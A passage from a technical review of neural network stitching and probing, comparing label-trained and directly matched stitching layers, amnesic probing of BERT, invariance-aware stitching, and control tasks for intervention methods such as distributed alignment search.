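| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.39 | 11.85 |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.50 | 25.19 |
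| Centred kernel alignment | 100 | 100 | 96.11 | 34.81 |

The label-trained stitches started from the directly matched ones and then trained for 30 passes through the data. Within a network, training on labels therefore made them fail a test they had passed at the start.

Within a network, direct matching was almost certain to score 100%, because the identity map reproduces a layer exactly and no other layer can have a smaller error. The comparison between networks is more informative: direct matching does far better than task-loss matching on ResNet-18, but on the vision transformer it barely beats guessing when accuracy is the score. Centred kernel alignment, which involves no stitch, does best on both.

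Near-ties probably explain some of the failures of task-loss matching. When most layers give almost full accuracy, a handful of test images can determine which one scores highest. This makes the exact percentages less alarming, but the score still can't be used to distinguish most layers.

Balogh and Jelasity offer further support for direct matching. They found that the accuracy of directly matched stitches correlated strongly with differences in linear probe accuracy between representations, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 when they reduced the rank of a layer's activations and 0.89 to 0.98 when they compared layers at different depths. But by this standard, two layers count as functionally alike if a linear probe scores the same on both, even if they contain different information, so the test can't settle a dispute about what probes measure.

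### Out-of-distribution activations

Balogh and Jelasity's explanation for the failures is that training on labels drives the stitch to produce out-of-distribution activations, meaning activations unlike those the receiver computes from real images. Their detector for each receiver layer starts as a classifier trained on the receiver's normal activations at that layer. From its class scores z₁, z₂, … they computed an energy:

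energy = −log Σ exp(z_k)

A confident classification gives a low energy. With three classes, the scores (10, 0, 0) give an energy of about −10, and (1, 1, 1) give about −2.1. The classifier was then trained further so that activations from CIFAR-like images had low energy and activations from 300,000 unrelated images had high energy.

They scored each stitch by the chance that a random stitched activation has a higher energy than a random normal one. A score of 0.5 means that the detector can't tell the two apart, and a score of 1 means that it separates them completely. Most label-trained stitches scored close to 1 even though they were accurate, except for early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. In contrast, directly matched stitches produced activations that looked abnormal only when their accuracy was low.

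ResNet layers have grids of different sizes, so resizing might have caused the abnormal activations. Balogh and Jelasity therefore built a ResNet in which every layer has the same grid size, and they found the same pattern.

The result is more convincing because the detectors were never trained on stitched activations, so they couldn't have learned the peculiarities of a particular stitch. But a detector is a separate network, and it may respond to differences that don't affect the receiver. A high score shows that the activations are unusual, but not that the receiver processes them unusually.

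Csiszárik and colleagues joined a network to itself with a stitch that started as the identity map, then trained the stitch to keep the accuracy while lowering the centred kernel alignment between the stitched and original activations. The alignment fell from 1 to below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed. For ordinary stitches between two ResNets, the average alignment was 0.92. The receiving network can therefore classify well from activations that are less similar to its own than those an ordinary stitch usually produces.

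*Model Alignment Search* (2025) argues that a stitch trained on a network's behaviour needs to produce only a small set of representations sufficient for that behaviour.

### Matching the layers above the join

A stitch can also be trained through the receiver's later layers without labels. Mai and colleagues did this by training stitches to reproduce the receiver's final features. For DINOv2 stitched into SigLIP2 after layer 2, a linear classifier on the resulting features reached 51.4% accuracy on the satellite images, about twice the 25.1% from training the stitch on labels alone. Training the stitch to match the receiver's activations at the join gave 49.4%, but training that stitch further on labels lowered accuracy to 33.1%. Training on labels therefore does not always give higher accuracy than matching activations.

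They also trained stitches after layer 22 to match final features on 1.1 million general images instead of satellite images. From DINOv2 to SigLIP2, accuracy on the satellite task was 53.8%, compared with 54.7% for a stitch trained on satellite images. From SigLIP2 to DINOv2, it was 50.0% compared with 50.8%. This result bears more directly on the worry about probes, because a stitch trained without labels or images from the task can hardly have learned the task. The classifier on top did learn from the labels, though, so the accuracy still comes from a linear probe on the stitched features.

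Athanasiadis and colleagues match the activations at the join and at every later layer up to the last one before the classifier. They call this *functional latent alignment*. Let h_l(x) be the stitched network's activations at layer l, and t_l(x) the receiver's own. The stitch minimises

Σ_l C_l E[‖h_l(x) − t_l(x)‖ / ‖t_l(x)‖]

The weights C_l sum to 1 and are equal by default. Dividing by the size of the receiver's activations stops layers with large values from dominating. If all the weight is on the join, the loss is a rescaled form of direct matching. The terms for later layers penalise an error at the join according to its effect on those layers, so errors that the receiver filters out add less to the loss.

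In the first version of their paper, Athanasiadis and colleagues tested the method on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 networks classified about 94% of normal images correctly and 0% of adversarial ones. When they trained stitches on adversarial images, label-trained stitches could make a pair of these networks robust. Functional latent alignment and direct matching gave some robustness only if at least one network in the pair already had it. These results are strong evidence that a label-trained stitch can learn an ability that neither network has.

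They also added a small marker for each class to the stitch's training images. Label-trained stitches relied on the markers and lost accuracy on clean images, while the two label-free methods kept their accuracy. But the label-free methods also relied on markers at fixed locations when the experimenters stitched deep layers of an ImageNet network into a CIFAR-10 network.

In a third test, the stitch was trained on images from only some of the ten classes and tested on all of them. A stitch trained with labels on aeroplanes alone can reach almost zero loss by making the receiver always answer "aeroplane", which is right for 10% of the test images. A stitch trained with functional latent alignment has to reproduce the differences between aeroplanes, and some of what it learns carries over to other classes. This method did best overall, but when both networks had learned CIFAR-10, it was ahead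 only when the stitch was trained on a single class. With more classes, direct matching and matching the receiver's outputs did about as well.

Functional latent alignment also joins deep sender layers to shallow receiver layers much better than shallow sender layers to deep receiver layers, and this pattern grew stronger as Athanasiadis and colleagues included more of the later layers. Labels are therefore not the only cause of the high accuracy between distant layers. A deep layer may retain enough information for the receiver's later layers to use. When Athanasiadis and colleagues averaged the scores for both directions, each layer's closest match was itself.

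None of these objectives can detect a difference that never shows up in the training images, such as whether a network relies on colour or shape when the two always vary together. The revised paper therefore replaces each training image with a new one, made by adjusting random noise until it produces almost the same activations in the sender as the original. Athanasiadis and colleagues then train the stitch on the new images, with the receiver's own response to them as the target. If the sender represents only colour, the new image has the right colour but need not contain the digit, so the receiver's response changes while the sender's activations stay almost the same. A stitch trained this way should do badly on ordinary images, as intended. By this test, networks trained to resist adversarial images are less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested. There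 is no independent measure of true similarity, so Athanasiadis and colleagues judge their method by whether it gives intuitive answers in cases like these.

### Control tasks for direct matching

A stitching layer fitted by direct matching also has capacity. In a late layer, the receiver's activations may form one tight cluster per class. An affine map then only has to send each of the sender's clusters to the receiver's cluster for the same class. The noise clusters of Smith and colleagues would be easy to match this way if each one corresponded to a class.

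A control for direct matching can change which activations are paired instead of changing the labels. An experimenter could pair the sender's activations for each cat with the receiver's activations for a different, randomly chosen cat, and do the same for every class. Regression could then learn only the receiver's average activation for each class. If the stitched network were as accurate as before, its accuracy would not depend on matching individual images. The drop in explained variance would show how much the original stitch had matched differences between images of the same class. Pairing cats with dogs would test whether the stitch can also map one class to a different one. None of the studies discussed here seems to have tried either control.

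Direct matching therefore doesn't replace control tasks. It rules out the possibility that a good score came from the stitch learning the task from labels, but it doesn't measure what the stitch could have fitted anyway. The stitched loss also can't be interpreted as usable information, because Almudévar and Ortega derive that interpretation for training with cross-entropy. When direct matching succeeds, it gives better evidence of a shared format than a successful label-trained stitch does. Its failures are weaker evidence of a difference, since Csiszárik and colleagues found working stitches at joins where direct matching collapsed. If direct matching gives 60% accuracy at a join and training on labels gives 90%, the missing 30 points may come from a correspondence that least squares couldn't find, or from what the stitch learned from the labels. The second explanation is hard to dismiss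 if the same stitch also learns arbitrary labels almost perfectly.

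## Information that is present and information that is used

A stitch can succeed with information that the sender doesn't use. A network *uses* information if removing or changing it alters the network's own output. Probing researchers have found that networks carry information they don't need, and have developed tests for use. Stitching complicates the question of use because the sender and the receiver may use different information.

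### Properties that a task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then probed the encoders for the tense of the main verb and for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. For each property they also built a *control dataset*, a subset of the training data in which every sentence has the same value of the property, such as past tense. Because the property never varies in this subset, it can't help an encoder choose between the three answers.

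The table shows the percentage accuracy of probes on an encoder that averages the states of a bidirectional LSTM. The ordinary data are a sample the same size as the control dataset. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary data | Pretrained word vectors, control data | Random word vectors, ordinary data | Random word vectors, control data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
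| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding a property constant during training barely changes the probe's accuracy. Starting from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones lowers the accuracy for tense by about 19 points, so much of the information the probe detects comes from the task used to pretrain the vectors. A researcher who saw only the 82.9% accuracy might have attributed it to the inference task.

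The control datasets weren't perfectly constant, because Ravichander and colleagues sorted sentences with an automatic parser, and the sorting agreed with the standard tense labels only 89% of the time. They avoided this problem in an artificial task, where the answer depends only on whether two strings begin with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c* at a random later position in half the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on encoders with fewer units, which suggests that spare capacity lets a network carry irrelevant information.

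These experiments show that a representation can contain a property the training task doesn't need, but they don't quite show that the network ignores that property. An encoder trained only on past-tense sentences might still change its answer if someone changed the tense, and testing this requires an intervention.

### Removing a property and measuring the damage

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT's representations and measured how well it still predicted words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it, projected the representation onto the directions the probe doesn't use, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until a new probe did no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.

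Removing many directions could hurt BERT whatever those directions contained, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows results for BERT's last layer, where each word has a vector of 768 numbers. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. The task was easy because the input included the word itself.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Most common label | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
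|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probe finds phrase boundaries far more often than guessing would, yet removing that information does no harm. Parts of speech clearly matter, since removing them does much more damage than removing random directions. The evidence that grammatical dependency matters is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest, because removing it left only 30 of the 768 directions, and random removal did almost as much damage.

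Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removing the property was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that high probe accuracy doesn't imply that the model uses the property.

The removed directions might also carry information that correlates with the property. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for dependencies, so the removal had taken away more than dependency information. This test somewhat overstates the recovery, because adding the labels without removing anything also raised accuracy by three to four points.

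Whether BERT uses a property depends on the task. When it had to predict hidden words, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it only to 57.3%. The effect is small, but the earlier result had suggested that BERT didn't use this information at all.

Linear removal also leaves information behind. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, new probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had apparently rebuilt the property from traces that a linear probe couldn't detect. This counts against the same paper's claim that a model can't use information if a probe predicts it no better than chance.

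In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method and its critics, Belinkov (2021) traces the gap to the design of probing. The network's original task plays no part once the researcher has extracted the representation, so the probe's score can't show whether the network's predictions depend on the property. Belinkov also cites evidence of a connection, including a study in which a model's predictions were more consistent with a property when that property had a short description length. A network may therefore be more likely to use a property that is easy to extract, but easy extraction doesn't establish that it does so in a particular case.

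### Which network uses the information?

Stitching seems to avoid this problem because it uses layers from a trained network as its decoder. If the stitched network classifies images well, the receiver's frozen layers must be using information from the sender.

This is a good argument about the stitched network, but it doesn't cover the sender's own behaviour. The intact sender is h(r(x)), where h is its upper part. The stitched network is g(s(r(x))), which doesn't contain h. If an experimenter replaced h with layers that output "cat" for every image, the stitching penalty would not change, so the penalty can't measure what the sender uses above the join.

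Training r to serve h does not ensure that r contains little beyond what h needs, although a defender of stitching could argue that it probably does. The encoders trained on control datasets kept properties that never varied in their training data. Untrained senders also stitch well at early layers, without having learned to use anything.

The score is also limited evidence about how the intact receiver works. A stitch can produce out-of-distribution activations, or send new information along directions that normally carry something else. When the colour models are stitched into a digit model, the receiver's frozen layers process information that the digit model did not need for its own task. High accuracy shows that the receiver can use the information after translation, but leaves open whether either intact network uses it.

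### Senders trained on coarse or random labels

Bansal and colleagues stitched senders trained with weaker labels into an ordinary ten-class network. They trained one sender only to tell CIFAR-10's animals from its objects, and the others on the ten classes with 10%, 50% or 100% of the labels randomised. Only the sender with fully random labels stitched badly in the first half of the layers.

The sender with coarse labels is the clearest case. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animal and four of object. If the sender's representation contained only the distinction between animals and objects, the stitched network could do no better than guess one class for every animal and one for every object, which would be right on 20% of images. Networks joined at early layers come close to the accuracy of an intact ten-class network, so the sender must pass on differences, such as those between cats and dogs,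 that its own output leaves out.

If the random labels are drawn uniformly from the ten classes, a sender trained with 50% random labels still gets the correct label for about 55% of its images and each wrong label for about 5%, so its training still rewards telling all ten classes apart. The success of the senders with partly random labels therefore shows that training tolerates noise, not that a stitch can recover distinctions the sender never had to learn.

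Fully random labels don't identify the real classes, but the failure of a sender trained on them doesn't show that it discarded information about those classes. To fit random labels, a network has to tell individual training images apart, which requires a lot of detail. That detail may not carry over to new images, or it may be in a form that a 1×1 stitch can't translate.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the early successes to the first layers learning general features, such as curve detectors, that suit many tasks. That may be right, but their untrained sender also had a low penalty at early joins, so some of what the coarse-label sender passes on may be leftover image detail. Comparing the coarse-label sender with an untrained one at each join would show how much its training contributed.

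The result also doesn't show that the coarse-label sender ignores the difference between cats and dogs. A network might recognise animals by detecting cat ears, dog muzzles and antlers, then counting each as evidence for "animal". Its output would be the same for cats and dogs, but its upper layers would depend on features that distinguish them. Alternatively, those layers might use only fur. The stitched network could be equally accurate in both cases.

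### Invariance-aware stitching

The colour and digit models showed that networks can be stitched together even when they rely on different cues. Athanasiadis and colleagues respond with *invariance-aware stitching*, which trains the stitch on images made from noise. It tests whether the receiver's output depends on anything the sender's representation leaves out.

For a training image x, the constructed image x′ has to satisfy

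‖r(x′) − r(x)‖ / ‖r(x)‖ ≤ ρ

where ρ is a small tolerance. Because the sender barely distinguishes the two images, the stitch in effect learns to answer for x what the receiver answers for x′. If the receiver depends on something that the sender discards, the stitched network will disagree with it on ordinary images.

The score is the *agreement probability*, which compares the two networks' full class probabilities on each image. This is stricter than accuracy because two networks can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes.

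Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four ResNet-18 senders into the same CIFAR-10 receiver. The senders were

- the receiver itself;
- a network trained from a different seed;
- a network trained with SimCLR;
- a network trained on images in which the colour of added pixels gives away the class.

The last sender does barely better than chance on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so it relies almost entirely on the added pixels. In the deep layers, ordinary stitching still gave high agreement for all four senders, whether the stitch learned from labels or from the receiver's outputs or activations. With the constructed images, the pixel-reliant sender's agreement soon fell to chance. The drop was sharper for each successive sender in the order listed.

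Training on the true labels gave the same result with the constructed images x′ as with x. This was expected, because x′ and x have the same label and nearly the same representation in the sender. The drop for the other objectives therefore probably didn't come from badly made images.

A second test again used class markers, here coloured pixels, which neither network had learned to use. The sender had learned ten ImageNet classes and the receiver CIFAR-10. Athanasiadis and colleagues measured agreement on marked test images, then subtracted the agreement measured after swapping the markers between classes. Under ordinary stitching, every objective, including direct matching, led the stitch to use the markers. Under invariance-aware stitching, the difference was much smaller and often close to zero.

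This is probably because the targets change. The receiver recognises the cat in an ordinary marked image, so the marker predicts the receiver's response and the stitch can learn the shortcut. The receiver may not recognise a cat in a constructed image that keeps the marker, and the marker then predicts its response much less well.

However, the constructed images start as noise, and ordinary networks can respond to such images in their own peculiar ways. Two networks that use the same cues in photographs might still disagree about the constructed images. This could partly explain why pairs of adversarially trained networks always agreed most in the comparison of robust and ordinary networks. Athanasiadis and colleagues take that result as support for the view that robust networks converge on a shared representation, but robust networks may just respond to strange images more consistently.

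The method reveals more about the receiver's own behaviour than ordinary stitching does, because it takes its targets from the intact receiver. But it still leaves out h. Suppose the sender keeps both colour and shape at the join, but its upper layers use only colour. An image with nearly the same activations as the original must have nearly the same colour and shape. A receiver that relies on shape will therefore respond to both images in the same way, and agreement will be high even though the two networks rely on different cues. The method can detect that the sender has lost information by the join, but not that it keeps information it never uses. Early layers lose little information, so the method should be least sensitive there.

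### Interventions with trained maps

Removing or swapping activations is a more direct test than stitching of whether a network uses the information in them. However, many interventions rely on a trained map to find the right activations, and that map can learn the task itself, just as a stitching layer can.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared several intervention methods on 29 grammatical tasks. In one task, a language model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Let f(b) be the model's activations for the first sentence, f(s) its activations for the second, and a a direction of length 1. The intervention replaces f(b) with

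f(b) + ((f(s) − f(b)) · a) a

This copies the value along a from the second sentence into the first and leaves everything else unchanged. If a carries the subject's number and the model uses it, the model should now predict "are".

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) freezes the language model and adjusts a direction until the intervention produces the desired word. Like a label-trained stitch, it fits a small component through frozen upper layers to get a chosen output. A linear probe can also supply the direction, but it learns only to separate the two kinds of sentence and gets no feedback from the layers above.

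For a control task, Arora and colleagues replaced the two target words with "dog" and "give" and kept the same two groups of sentences. They measured each effect as a log odds-ratio, which is zero if the intervention doesn't change the model's preference between the two words. Selectivity is again the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. The table gives averages over all tasks for four Pythia models.

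| Model parameters | DAS, effect | Probe, effect | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS has much larger effects than the probe, but most of its advantage disappears once the control effect is subtracted. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the difference between the real and control effects can average at most 3.34 where the real effect was largest, so the control effect there must average at least 7.40. No grammatical mechanism links singular subjects to "dog", so DAS must have found a direction that steers the model to an arbitrary word. DAS also found effects in an untrained Pythia model.

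The probe's higher selectivity in the larger models doesn't show that it found a better feature. The control keeps the same two groups of sentences, and the probe learns only to tell the groups apart, so it finds the same direction for both tasks and cannot learn "dog" and "give". The control does reveal the capacity of DAS, but it only renames the classes, like permuting them in a stitching experiment, so it doesn't measure how many arbitrary groupings DAS could learn.

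Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider the extreme case of the worry about capacity. They study *causal abstraction*, in which a network counts as implementing an algorithm if interventions on its activations have the same effects as interventions on the algorithm's variables. An *alignment map* converts the activations into new coordinates, the experimenter swaps some of these, and the inverse map converts the result back.

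They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm perfectly if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Two of these assumptions are that different inputs have different activations and that the layers above can produce every output from some set of activations.

Unrestricted stitching is trivial for a similar reason. If the sender keeps the classes separate, a stitch can map every image of a class to one stored input that the receiver classifies correctly, regardless of what information either network uses.

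Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that this problem also occurs in practice. In their task, a language model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". With nonlinear alignment maps, randomly initialised language models matched an algorithm for this task in 100% of interventions. The smallest trained Pythia models also matched it, although they can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the map therefore provides information that the match alone doesn't, which is also a reason to plot stitched accuracy against the capacity of the stitch.

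Restricting a map to linear functions doesn't remove the need for a control task. DAS, as Arora and colleagues used it, is linear and has only one direction, but it still learned to produce arbitrary words. Sutter and colleagues say that the problem doesn't arise with linear maps, which is true of their theorem because it needs far more flexible maps to guarantee a perfect match.

### Removing a direction from a stitched pair

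An experimenter can test use in a stitched pair by removing information from the sender's representation and observing two outputs, the sender's own and the stitched network's. Let w be a direction of length 1 that a probe has found for some property, and let m be the sender's average activations. The operation

P(r) = r − (w · (r − m)) w

sets every input's value along w to the average. With L as the loss on each network's own task, the two effects are

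effect on the sender = L(h(P(r))) − L(h(r))

effect on the stitched network = L(g(s(P(r)))) − L(g(s(r)))

The stitch keeps the weights it learned before the removal.

Suppose a sender represents four equally common classes with two numbers, with cats as (1, 1), dogs as (1, −1), cars as (−1, 1) and ships as (−1, −1). The sender's task is to tell animals from objects, and its upper part uses only the first number. The receiver separates all four classes, and an affine stitch lets it do so from the sender's two numbers.

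| Direction removed | Sender's accuracy on two classes | Stitched accuracy on four classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| First number | 50% | 50% |
| Second number | 100% | 50% |

Removing the second number halves the stitched accuracy but has no effect on the sender. The sender's representation therefore contains information that the stitched network uses and the sender doesn't. The stitching penalty alone doesn't show this difference, because it is zero here.

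A third measurement would remove the same property from the receiver's own activations at the join and check whether its normal output changes. With a colour model as sender and a digit model as receiver, removing colour should severely impair the sender and the stitched network but barely affect the intact receiver. That pattern would show that the stitch had given the receiver's layers a new use.

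Trained networks would need more care than the example. The sender and the stitched network may have different tasks, in which case their losses aren't directly comparable. The experimenter can instead compare the effect of removing the property from each network with the effect of removing random directions from the same network, as Elazar and colleagues did. A property may also occupy many directions, and removing hundreds of them would damage almost any network. In a convolutional network, the experimenter has to remove the directions at every position on the grid.

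Keeping the old stitch after removing directions tests whether this particular stitched network uses them, while retraining the stitch tests whether the receiver could do the task without them. If retraining returns accuracy to its old level, the sender's representation must contain other information that gives the same answer.

A null result for the sender is weak evidence when many nonlinear layers remain above the join, because those layers may recover the property from traces that linear removal missed. Probing the sender's later layers after the removal would show whether they had rebuilt the property in a linearly readable form.

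The result at the last join is largely predictable if both networks learned the same classes. The stitched network there is usually just a linear probe on the sender, and this probe will be close to the sender's own classifier. A removal will therefore affect the stitched network's output and the sender's output about equally, even if the receiver's features are completely different.

The test is more informative at earlier joins and when the sender has a different task from the receiver, like Bansal and colleagues' coarse-label sender. An experimenter could remove the directions that separate cats from dogs at a middle layer of the sender. If the stitched network then confused cats with dogs, but the sender still distinguished animals from objects as well as before, part of the ten-class accuracy would have come from information that the sender carried but didn't appear to use.
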